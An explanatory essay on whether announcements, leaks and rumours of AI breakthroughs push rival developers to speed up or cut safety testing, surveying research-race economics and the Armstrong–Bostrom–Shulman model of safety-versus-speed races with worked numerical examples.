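# Do public claims of AI breakthroughs intensify racing between developers?

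## What counts as a breakthrough claim and what counts as racing

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Each company trains large models using a lot of computing power, tests them, and then sells access to them or publishes them for others to run. When one company announces a large advance, or news of an advance gets out, the others have to decide whether to change their plans. They may spend more, move sooner or test less, but they may also carry on as before or stop competing.

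The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies voiced support. One obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. News of a rival's progress bears directly on that expectation. That same month, OpenAI was unusually open about acting on such news. It wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had heard rumours that two famous mathematical problems had been solved, and had launched its own attempt partly because of them.

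### Four kinds of claim

A breakthrough claim is news that a developer has made a large advance, whether the developer announces it or it spreads by leak or rumour. A rival is another developer that learns of the claim and could reach the same capability. Rivals can check some kinds of claims more fully than others.

A product launch is the hardest kind of breakthrough claim to doubt, because a rival can buy access and test the product the same day. Moonshot AI's 2026 launch of its Kimi K3 model showed competitors the company's limits as well as its strength. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model.

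Outsiders can check much less when the result comes from an unreleased model. They could examine OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, but they could not use the model that produced it or find out where it fails. Such a result gives only partial evidence of internal capability, meaning what a developer's unreleased systems can do.

Warnings about dangerous capabilities can also act as breakthrough claims. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme, Project Glasswing, to help defenders repair the affected systems. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, treats this as the model case of a message with two audiences, because defenders learned of a hazard and competitors learned that Anthropic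 had built something able to find it. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Anthropic also published benchmark summaries with the warning, so competitors did not have to infer the model's progress from the warning alone.

Nobody vouches for the content of a leak or rumour, so a rival can respond to an advance that hasn't been made. The rumour that reached OpenAI, for example, overstated the work behind it, which concerned a related but lesser problem.

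### Talk of a race

General talk about an AI race, and about who must win it, is different from a claim that a particular system can do a particular task. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. *AAAI 2018 Notes* (Abel, 2018), a computer scientist's notes from the conference where the paper was presented, outlines the scheme. Race talk alone can crowd out broad debate and consultation, and it can start a real race. When the talk and a real race exist together, developers may cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict rises. If somebody wins, power could also be concentrated and abused.

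The most important claim here is that talk can start a race by acting as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company or government that believes others are racing has a reason to race too, and doing so confirms what the others feared. This can happen without any new capability. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a 2019 review of ethics guidelines, took up the argument, holding that the race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed changing the story, for instance towards cooperation on safety-critical systems.

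Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He places the race that does exist mainly among companies headquartered in the United States, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects race rhetoric from company leaders and the US government, but takes the view that no race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) is under way.

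There is good evidence that people use race rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a journalist who writes with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also recounts a 2017 pitch in which OpenAI's Sam Altman asked US intelligence officials for billions in public funding, arguing that China already had a "Manhattan Project" for AGI under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. These cases show that people use the rhetoric and why, but they don't measure how much faster anyone moved, or how much testing anyone dropped, because of it.

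A specific capability claim is easier to study than a broad claim about the AI race because it has a date and a named system, so rivals' behavior before and after can be compared. In practice, people often make the two kinds of claim together. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the same day that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. According to Transformer, the launch also prompted new calls for deregulation. But Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, so it seems much more likely that R1 was used to justify a decision already made than that it caused the decision.

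### Speed and safety are separate outcomes

Many definitions of racing combine two outcomes, greater speed and reduced safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes competitive dynamics as rapid development and deployment that increases the risk of unsafe releases. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* gives the usual reason for combining the two, which is that a team can improve its chance of winning by relaxing precautions, and the prize is large enough to tempt it to do so. This is a plausible hypothesis about how speed and safety relate, but including it in the definition makes it impossible to test.

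Acceleration means that a claim leads a rival to invest sooner or more than it had planned. For Ding, this could mean bringing forward a training run or moving computing power and engineers to an immediate push. The safety margin is the testing time, staff, safeguards and release conditions that a developer keeps beyond the minimum needed to ship.

Suppose a rival plans to release a model in 12 weeks, with 4 weeks to finish training and 8 for testing. Then a competitor announces a breakthrough. The rival could rent more computing power, finish training in 2 weeks and still test for 8, releasing at week 10. This is acceleration with the safety margin intact. Or it could spend nothing extra, finish training on the old schedule and test for only 4 weeks, releasing at week 8 without accelerating any investment. Cutting the tests is cheaper and brings the release two weeks earlier than renting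 computing power does, which is roughly why people worry. An outsider who sees only release dates would count both responses as racing and could not tell which one cut testing.

Dates can mislead in other ways. The rival could keep its 8 weeks but move half the testers to another project, or drop a condition that a model must meet before release. Either change would shrink its margin without changing the release date. Some of the response may also never show up in a release, because a developer can use a stronger model internally for months before selling it.

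In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can raise the risk of disaster by developing faster, even if it skips no safety tests. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate that neither of the two firms controls. Once the leading firm's capability passes that level, both firms face a chance of disaster that rises, or at least does not fall, as the gap widens. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding back, under set conditions, so that safety can catch up. Whether the real world works this way depends on how much developers can speed up safety research with money they would otherwise spend on faster training. The model assumes they can't.

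A claim can also discourage a rival, who then slows or abandons an effort because winning now looks less likely or less valuable. Studies that measure only acceleration will miss this effect.

### Five routes from claim to response

A rival may respond to feasibility news, meaning news that something is possible. For example, a project might cost 20 and be worth 100 if it works. A company that gives it a 10% chance of working expects to lose 10 and doesn't pursue it. If a credible claim raises that estimate to 50%, the company expects to gain 30, even though it has learned nothing new about the method.

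Position news is what a rival learns about who is ahead and by how much. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that when states learn one another's capabilities, those that discover they are close take more risks, while those that discover they are far apart take fewer. Position news can also concern how a developer uses its computing power, not just its finished systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cautions that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own internal research. This is a forecast by people who broadly favour disclosure, not an observed case.

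A claim may also reveal some of the method, even if only a hint about which part of a problem to attack. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI got such a hint when word of his work reached the company. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw any of that work before its release.

News of a hazard should make rivals more careful, and bad news did slow firms down in at least one other industry. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld adverse event reports on medical devices. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that the rate of innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because of what firms learned about competitors' products.

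An AI warning is harder to predict because it carries position news as well. Ding writes the rival's net gain from accelerating as

*v* − *c* − *h*,

where *v* is the commercial value of moving early, *c* is the ordinary cost of doing so, and *h* is the extra expected cost of rushing once the danger is confirmed. Without a confirmed danger, *h* drops out. The value *v* is higher if the developer that gave the warning has reached an advanced stage but its rival can still catch up. In Ding's numerical example *v* is 10 in that case and 0 otherwise, while *c* and *h* are both 3. Before any news the rival thinks advanced progress unlikely, and its expected gain from accelerating is −1.4. A confirmed hazard raises the probability of advanced progress to 70%, so the expected gain becomes 7 − 3 − 3 = 1. The rival now wants to hurry, having just learned that hurrying is more dangerous. (This takes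 the warning at face value. A shrewder rival would also ask which developers choose to issue warnings.) If the lead were too large to contest, Ding notes, the sign would flip and the same news would discourage investment.

The last route is through investors, customers or governments, who hear the claim and press the rival to respond, even if the rival's engineers have learned nothing from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the quarterly pressure on public companies to show progress leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. A company under this pressure may want something to announce more than it wants a better model, and shortening the testing period lets it announce sooner.

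### The problem of the counterfactual

To prove that a claim caused a rival's response, we would have to know what the rival would have done without the claim, and nobody observes that.

The effect of a claim needs to be separated from the effect of the capability behind it. After a strong product launch, a rival may lose customers because the product is better, and it would have had to respond even without any publicity. Developers also use much the same chips and published research, so several may reach a similar point at about the same time without influencing each other. The medical-device study separates the two effects unusually well, since the devices stayed the same and only the information about them changed. In AI, rumours and results from unreleased models come closest to these conditions, because customers cannot switch to a product that is not on sale.

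A rival's response to a claim must also be distinguished from what it already planned to do. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index of model performance. Anthropic can hardly have trained the model in those few days, though it may have chosen the release date in response. Some commentators suspect that US companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* calls the sequence consistent with that strategy but finds no public evidence to confirm it. OpenAI's conduct after the Mythos warning is similarly ambiguous. It soon expanded a programme giving selected users access to its cybersecurity tools, but it had run that programme since February. Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Ding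 advises separating new capability work from purely defensive steps and comparing a rival's actions with its earlier computing and release schedules, although those schedules are mostly secret.

Even a company's own explanation does not settle whether it was racing. OpenAI attributes its mathematical effort to both the rumours and a leap in its new model's performance, and Buckmaster told Scientific American that the company apparently already had a team working on the problem.

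Theorists address the counterfactual problem by building models in which only the news changes and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This approach requires assuming how firms decide, and it does not always yield a single prediction. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk. Other researchers use event studies, which measure how far share prices depart from their expected path in the days around an announcement. These price changes reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what managers then do.

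A difference-in-differences study compares how a group affected by news changes over time with how a similar, unaffected group changes. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) uses this method to study how the approval of a competitor's drug changes drug makers' willingness to disclose what they learned in clinical trials. The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the news. There are few leading AI developers, and nearly all hear of every major claim within hours, so it is hard to find one that the news did not affect.

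## Research race models: when news of a rival's progress speeds a firm up

Economists have modelled research races since the late 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. Typically, two firms work towards the same discovery, and the first to make it wins a prize. In the models below, firms can only spend more or less, change what they work on, or leave the race. They cannot trade safety for speed, so the effect of news alone is easier to see.

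### The basic race

A firm's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not yet done so. At a steady hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a firm working alone would wait five years on average. Let *a* be the firm's hazard rate and *b* its competitor's. The race then lasts 1/(*a* + *b*) years on average, and the firm wins it with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the prize is *V* and the firm pays *c* a year until somebody wins, its expected profit is

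(*aV* − *c*) / (*a* + *b*).

Kim and Poggi (2025) use payoffs of this form in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. If a firm discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*, the denominator becomes *a* + *b* + *r*.

The formula does not determine whether a firm should work harder when its competitor does, and two early papers reached opposite conclusions. In Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for its research programme at the start, and a firm invests less when its rivals put in more effort. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 model, each firm keeps paying until the race ends, and a firm invests more when its rivals put in more effort.

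An invented example shows why the timing of payment matters. The prize is 100, and a firm can run at a hazard rate of 0.2 or, for more money, 0.4. Its competitor either runs at 0.2 or has sped up to 0.8. Doubling its speed raises the firm's chance of winning from 50% to 67% against the slow competitor, and from 20% to 33% against the fast one. If the firm pays up front, the faster programme costs an extra 15. If it pays as it goes, the slower programme costs 4 a year and the faster one 18.

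| What doubling its speed brings the firm | Competitor at 0.2 | Competitor at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra expected winnings | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Extra cost, paid up front | 15 | 15 |
| Extra expected cost, paid as the race runs | 20 | 11 |

Extra speed wins less against the fast competitor however the firm pays. But a fast competitor also ends the race sooner, and a firm that pays by the year then has fewer years to pay for. So the firm that pays up front speeds up only against the slow competitor, and the firm that pays as it goes speeds up only against the fast one. (Loury's result is about firms of similar strength. A firm already working much faster than its competitor may answer a challenge with more investment even when it pays up front.)

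AI developers commit money early when they build data centres, but they pay for staff and rented computing power only while a project continues. If research race models are a guide, news that a competitor is spending more should speed up existing projects more than it brings forward new construction.

### Who is ahead

In these simple models, success comes in one jump, and a firm that has worked for four years is no closer to it than one that started yesterday. A firm would therefore have no partial progress to report in a breakthrough claim. One firm can be ahead of another only if the model divides the race into stages.

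Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) asked when a small head start is enough to end a race. If progress is predictable and visible to everyone, and the leader can always match a burst of effort by the follower, the follower can never get ahead. It therefore has no reason to spend anything and drops out, and the leader, with no rival left, can slow down. This result, called pre-emption, no longer holds if the follower can leapfrog the leader, either through a lucky discovery or by catching up unseen before the leader reacts.

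Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races with several uncertain steps and found that firms try hardest when they are level. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, works with a two-step version that is small enough to solve. Each firm chooses its hazard rate, and its running cost rises with the square of that rate. Its best effort is then proportional to what it would gain by completing its next step. With the prize and the cost parameter both set to 1 and no discounting, the equations give these efforts:

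| Steps the firm has left | Steps its competitor has left | Firm's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

If a competitor credibly announces that it has completed the first step, a firm that still has both steps to go cuts its effort by about 30%, because completing the first step would now only bring it level. A firm that has quietly completed the first step itself raises its effort by about three quarters. Its position was worth 0.62 of the prize when it was ahead and is worth only 0.33 in an even race, so it has much more to gain by finishing. An outsider who doesn't know how far a firm has got therefore can't predict whether the announcement will slow it down or speed it up.

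The effect of the news also depends on what the firm already suspected. When firms cannot see each other's progress, a firm still on the first step becomes more pessimistic as time passes, and in Kocourek's model it reduces its effort even without any news. It thinks it increasingly likely that its competitor is ahead, but never becomes certain, because a competitor that had been ahead for long would probably have won by now. The firm therefore learns less from an announcement late in the race.

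The finding that effort peaks when firms are level depends on the race having a finishing line. Kocourek contrasts this finding with a model by Hörner (2004) in which the race never ends and whichever firm is ahead collects a steady income. In that model, competition is not necessarily fiercest when the firms are closest.

### Learning that the task is possible

The models so far assume that both firms know the discovery can be made. Choi (1991) dropped that assumption. According to Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), Choi's race has two stages, nobody knows how hard the first one is, and no firm can hide its success. When one firm completes the first stage, the other falls behind but also learns that the stage is probably easier than it had feared. In Choi's model the benefit of this news always outweighs the harm of falling behind,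 so the competitor's success leaves the lagging firm better off.

In Song and Zhao's model, the first stage is either solvable or impossible, so a single success can change beliefs sharply. Suppose two firms start with even odds, each would solve a solvable stage at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and each would announce a success immediately. After two years with no announcement, each firm knows that both have failed so far and puts the chance that the stage is solvable at 12%. If one firm then announces a solution, the other raises its estimate to 100%.

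A breakthrough claim usually suggests to rivals both that the project can succeed and that they are behind. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study how the organiser of an innovation contest should handle this. Telling contestants about one another's progress relieves their doubts about whether the project can succeed, but it can also lead those who are behind to put in less effort.

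A rival's announced success can raise a firm's estimate of its own chances while shrinking the prize left to win. For example, suppose a project costs 2 and would bring a prize of 10, but the firm gives it only a 0.15 chance of success. The expected prize is 1.5, less than the cost, so the firm waits. Then a competitor announces that it has succeeded at the same project, and the firm raises its estimate to 0.5. The firm will now come second at best, so less of the prize may remain. If 6 remains, the expected prize is 3 and the firm invests, expecting to gain 1. If only 3 remains, the expected prize is 1.5 and the firm still waits. The claim speeds this firm up only if more than 4 is left for the runner-up.

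The same claim can stop a project that would have gone ahead. Suppose a more optimistic firm gave itself a 0.4 chance at the start. Its expected prize was 4, above the cost of 2, so it would have invested. The claim raises its chance to 0.5, but if the remaining prize is 3, the expected prize falls to 1.5, and a firm that has spent nothing gives up. If it had already spent half the money, it would carry on, because the remaining cost of 1 is less than 1.5. Sunk costs therefore make a firm less likely to give up, and the companies that train the largest AI models have already spent a great deal.

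A firm may respond to a rival's progress partly by redirecting its spending without changing the total. In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm can build the product with an old technology or first research a new one that would make building faster. Suppose building takes an average of five years with the old technology and one year with the new, and discovering the new technology takes an average of two and a half years. At first, research is the better plan for both firms. Once one firm has the new technology, it needs an average of one more year to finish. The other firm then has a 17% chance of winning if it switches to building with the old technology, compared with 14% if it continues its research. Kim and Poggi call this switch the fall-back strategy. If AI developers behaved this way, they would respond to a breakthrough claim by moving people from long-term research to the next release,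 and a study that measured only total spending would miss the change.

### Why a firm would announce

If a claim can spur rivals on, a firm needs a reason to make one, and the reason economists have studied most is deterrence. In Kocourek's model, firms can prove that they have completed the first step without revealing how. This proof discourages a rival that has not completed the step but speeds up one that has or soon will. Kocourek finds, partly by numerical methods, that the choice to announce depends on a single quantity, the cost parameter multiplied by the discount rate and divided by the prize. Above about 0.17, firms announce at once, since a rival that is behind will probably stay behind for a long time. Below about 0.11, they never announce. In between, each firm would prefer the other to announce first. A firm never announces second, because that would only show its rival that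 the race is level.

Kocourek and Kováč's 2026 paper of the same title and a 2026 paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang continue this line of work. In Ding's summary, Kocourek and Kováč set out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing, while Shao, Wu and Zhang model milestones that show both that a goal is feasible and that the announcer's lead has grown. Firms in the second model disclose when the news deters rivals more than it encourages them. This matches the mixed hypothesis that *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) tested on drug-trial data.

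Disclosure can also deter a rival by signaling that the leading firm means to continue. In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, the leader must decide whether to drop its project or invest in a second stage. Publishing its intermediate results may give the follower useful knowledge, but it may also persuade the follower to quit.

Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, study firms that announce a pending patent, which reveals that a new technology exists but not how it works. The follower uses the news that the leader has succeeded to reassess its own chances. If the two firms' research projects have little in common, the follower learns little about its own prospects from the leader's success, and is deterred mainly by the risk of infringing the patent. If the projects are very similar, the follower concludes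 that its own work will probably succeed too and invests, so a leader who foresees this does not announce the patent. Angenendt and Ganglmair also searched US firms' press releases and found more of these announcements where competing firms were less alike, and in industries where a firm's best response to an aggressive competitor is to cut back rather than match it.

On this account, AI developers should be expected to stay quiet about their progress, because they work in such similar ways that one company's success is good evidence of what the others could do. The size of the prize in AI is another reason to expect secrecy. In Kocourek's model, a larger prize pushes firms towards secrecy. In Kim and Poggi's, firms also conceal their discoveries when the stakes are high, provided the law gives strong protection to a firm that was already using a technology before someone else patented it.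 Yet AI developers often announce advances. Either they expect announcements to deter rivals more than these models suggest, or they are mostly addressing other audiences.

An obvious reason for a firm to disclose its progress is to attract investors. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983) studied a firm that needs outside money for its research and knows more about its prospects than potential investors do. It can persuade them by disclosing some of what it knows, but rivals also learn from the disclosure. Disclosure is persuasive because a firm with good prospects can give away more than a firm with poor ones. An AI developer raising billions for computing power is in much the same position, so it may accept speeding up a rival in order to get funding. But the need for money cannot explain every announcement. Angenendt and Ganglmair's examples include a lighting manufacturer founded in 1951, which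 would not have been seeking start-up funding.

The timing of announcements is also informative. In Song and Zhao's model, the first firm to disclose a solution to the first stage earns a reward, but disclosure also lets its rival start on the second stage. A firm that succeeds early discloses and takes the reward, while one that succeeds later hides its success and works on the second stage alone, hoping that its rival will soon give up. A firm quits if it goes long enough without succeeding or hearing that its rival has. A long silence from a competitor could therefore mean that it has failed, that it has given up or that it is well into the second stage.

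Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, find that openness can quicken a race even when nobody has a breakthrough to report. Their firms watch for signs that a project is bound to fail, and the first to invest takes the whole payoff if the project is sound. When failures stay private, a firm that sees nobody else investing can't tell whether the others have found a fatal flaw, so it waits for more evidence of its own. When every failure becomes public, hearing of none is evidence that the project is sound. Two firms that share their failures become confident enough to invest in half the time one firm would need alone, and then each tries to invest before the other. The shared knowledge only makes them invest sooner, and their profits stay at zero. In a variant where firms differ in how much they disclose, the less open firm has the advantage,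 which may be one reason firms are reluctant to be the first to open up.

### Claims that nobody can check

Most of these models assume that a firm can announce only what it has. Kocourek rules out cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and impossible to verify. Kocourek's example of a verifiable announcement is a drug company publishing audited trial results without details of the drug. Angenendt and Ganglmair assume that only a firm with a patent application can announce one. The models are therefore of little help in understanding rumours or a chief executive's hints about what is running in the laboratory.

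A rival that hears an unverifiable claim should ask what the speaker would gain if the claim were false. If a claim would make rivals back off, every firm would want to make it, so rivals should ignore it. A firm that had only its rivals to think about would not invent a claim that made them work harder. But public claims also reach investors and customers, who may reward an impressive claim before anyone finds out whether it is true, so a firm may still gain from a false claim that provokes its rivals.

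This has long happened in the software industry, where products that companies announce and then deliver very late or never are called vaporware. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed that announcing a product in advance can persuade buyers to wait for it and so determine which of two incompatible technologies wins the market. In terms of the worked example, the announcement reduces the rival's remaining prize before there is anything to sell. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) concluded from a study of software announcements that some firms used vaporware deliberately to keep competitors out.

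A claim is more credible if the truth will come out soon and being wrong would hurt whoever made it. Announcing a price and a launch date two weeks away is a much stronger signal than remarking that the company has something remarkable internally. Partial demonstrations also add credibility, and a mathematical proof is an unusually good one.

A denial of a breakthrough is harder to support than a claim of one. Kocourek notes that a firm cannot credibly show that it has *not* made a breakthrough, so a developer cannot calm its rivals just by saying that it is still stuck. As a partial remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Firms have to commit before anyone knows what there will be to reveal, and could do so, for instance, by placing an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, inside the company.

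A rival may reasonably act on a claim that it thinks is probably false. In the worked example with a remaining prize of 6, investing gains 1 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the firm's odds are the same as before the news, and investing loses 0.5. The firm should therefore invest if it thinks the claim has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. Waiting for proof would be better still if the delay did not reduce the possible gain. If the delay would halve that gain, the firm should invest at once only if it thinks the claim is more likely true than not. Poor information therefore restrains a race less than one might hope, especially when an attempt requires little investment and a late start would lose much of the possible gain. The rumour that helped to launch OpenAI's successful attempt on the Navier–Stokes equations was exaggerated.

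### Which conditions hold among AI developers

A claim speeds a rival up if it raises the expected prize from below the cost of the effort to above it, and discourages the rival if it does the reverse. Otherwise the rival's decision whether to invest stays the same, though the firm may still change how hard it works. A claim is therefore most likely to matter to a firm that was already close to indifferent about investing.

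Whether a rival's progress speeds up an AI developer depends a good deal on what the runner-up can still win. A patent shuts the second firm out, but no patent stops several companies from selling equally capable models, and customers can change supplier. Claude Opus 5 quickly overtook Kimi K3, which suggests that product leads can be short and that the prize for arriving second, or next with something better, is often large. That gives developers a reason to speed up. The reason is weaker when the reward is mainly for being first. The second team to solve a famous problem gets little fame, although a company might still want to show that its model can do it.

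The leading developers also seem close enough to overtake one another, so the pre-emption result, in which a tiny lead ends the contest, seems to describe them poorly. Harris and Vickers's level race seems to fit them better. Judging by the same models, a convincing claim might well discourage a company a year or more behind the frontier, at least from pursuing the goal in question. Such a company could aim at something cheaper instead, as in Kim and Poggi's fall-back strategy, so its withdrawal from one race might look from outside like a burst of new products.

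News that something is feasible probably matters less at the frontier than Choi's model suggests, at least for general progress. Companies already spending billions on larger models do not doubt that larger models will be better, so they learn little from one more strong result. Such news should matter much more when it concerns a particular capability that they had thought out of reach or not worth trying. Rumours about specific, surprising results are therefore likely to set off more new projects than another high score on a familiar test.

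A rival also has to be able to respond, which the simple models take for granted by letting a firm buy as much speed as it likes. A company as short of computing capacity as Moonshot was after launching Kimi K3 cannot easily add a training run in response to a competitor's news. It can move computing power and people from other work, but its total resources may not grow for months.

The hardest condition to judge is whether the race has a finish line. If AI progress is a long series of temporary leads, rivals can still win most of the future prize after each claim, so they have reason to keep investing. But if some developer could reach a point from which nobody could catch up, perhaps AI that does most AI research on its own, companies that believed this and thought themselves level would have the strongest reason to speed up on hearing that a competitor was close. A credible claim that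 a competitor had already passed that point would give them reason to stop, since nothing would be left to win, but they would have strong reason to doubt it.

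## Models in which speed costs safety: does knowing rivals' capabilities raise the risk?

In an ordinary research race, a firm that hears of a rival's progress can spend more, change direction or quit. A developer of dangerous technology can also skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of that choice and concludes that a race is more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are. Results are more mixed in later models and in the 2013 paper's own formulas.

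### Trading safety for a lead

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. Because no team can speed up by spending more, a team can respond to news about a rival only by changing its safety level.

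A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 2, a team with a capability of 2 can keep all its precautions and still beat any reckless team with a capability below 1.

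Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, they know only their own (private information), or they know everyone's (public information).

In the **no-information** case, a team does not know even its own capability. It knows its staff and budget but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work, so it cannot tell how capable those resources make it. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013.

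If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and both keep full safety, neither has a reason to cut it. Lowering its safety level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point, and each extra win is worth 1. But it would also add a 1% risk of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. In general, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

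**Private information.** A team that knows it is strong expects to win, so cutting precautions would mostly add risk to races it would win anyway. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by cutting them. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team always wins, and when capabilities are random, its average capability is two thirds of µ, or 4/3 in the example. This gives an average safety level of 2/3 and a disaster risk of 1/3.

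When information is public, meaning that teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on how close the runner-up is. Suppose the gap in capability is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader's safety level is 0.5, the runner-up can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from letting the leader win. To overtake, it would have to go just below a safety level of 0.25, which would also be worth about 0.25, so it has no reason to do so. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake. The leader's safety level is therefore the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two exactly level teams take no precautions.

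The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for this example and for one with less enmity and a narrower spread of capabilities.

| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |

### Why the ranking reverses

When developers know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, the overall risk is higher if enmity between them is high and lower if it is low. In both cases, learning about the rival makes some races safer and others riskier.

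With an enmity of 1, the leader takes more care under public information than under private information if the runner-up has less than half its capability, which is true of exactly half of all races. The average risk is still higher under public information, because a strong leader is already careful under private information and has little room to improve. For example, a leader with a capability of 1.8 runs a 10% risk under private information. It can drop that risk to zero if it learns that its rival is at 0.5, but it raises the risk to 80% if it learns that its rival is at 1.6.

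With an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up is more willing to let the leader win, so it is a threat only if it is closer in capability. The leader takes more care under public information than under private information if the runner-up has less than two thirds of its capability, which is true of two thirds of races. There is also more risk to remove. When the spread of capabilities is narrow, recklessness has more effect on who wins, and under private information even the strongest possible team keeps only two thirds of its precautions.

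Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on the spread of capabilities, µ, as well as on enmity. Under private information, the risk is high only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, the top two teams need only be close, and the chance of that falls much more slowly. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information when µ is below 5/3 and more dangerous when µ is above it. The paper's headline claim that more knowledge of capabilities means more danger is therefore too general. Moving from no information to either private or public information increases the danger, but moving from private to public information can increase or reduce it.

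The step from no information to private information is also the larger one in the table. Teams become much more reckless when they learn their own capability, even if they know nothing about each other's. A breakthrough claim could have the same effect if the rival's success shows which approach works. Every company could then judge how well placed it is, and the badly placed ones would have the least to lose by cutting corners. This probably matters less now than it would have in 2013, because the leading developers already have a fair idea of where they stand from comparing their models on shared tests.

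### When the better team can lose

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. They keep two competitors, in their case states developing a military technology, and let the lower score win sometimes. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first competitor wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A competitor that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

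Luck matters most to competitors that know they are close. Suppose two competitors know they are equally capable, and each has an enmity of 1 and a safety level of *s*. If one lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times the reduction, where *m* is the decisiveness. Each extra win is worth *s*, but the competitor also takes on extra risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* is 2/*m*. Equally capable competitors therefore keep a tenth of their precautions at a decisiveness of 20, half at 4, and all of them at 2 or below.

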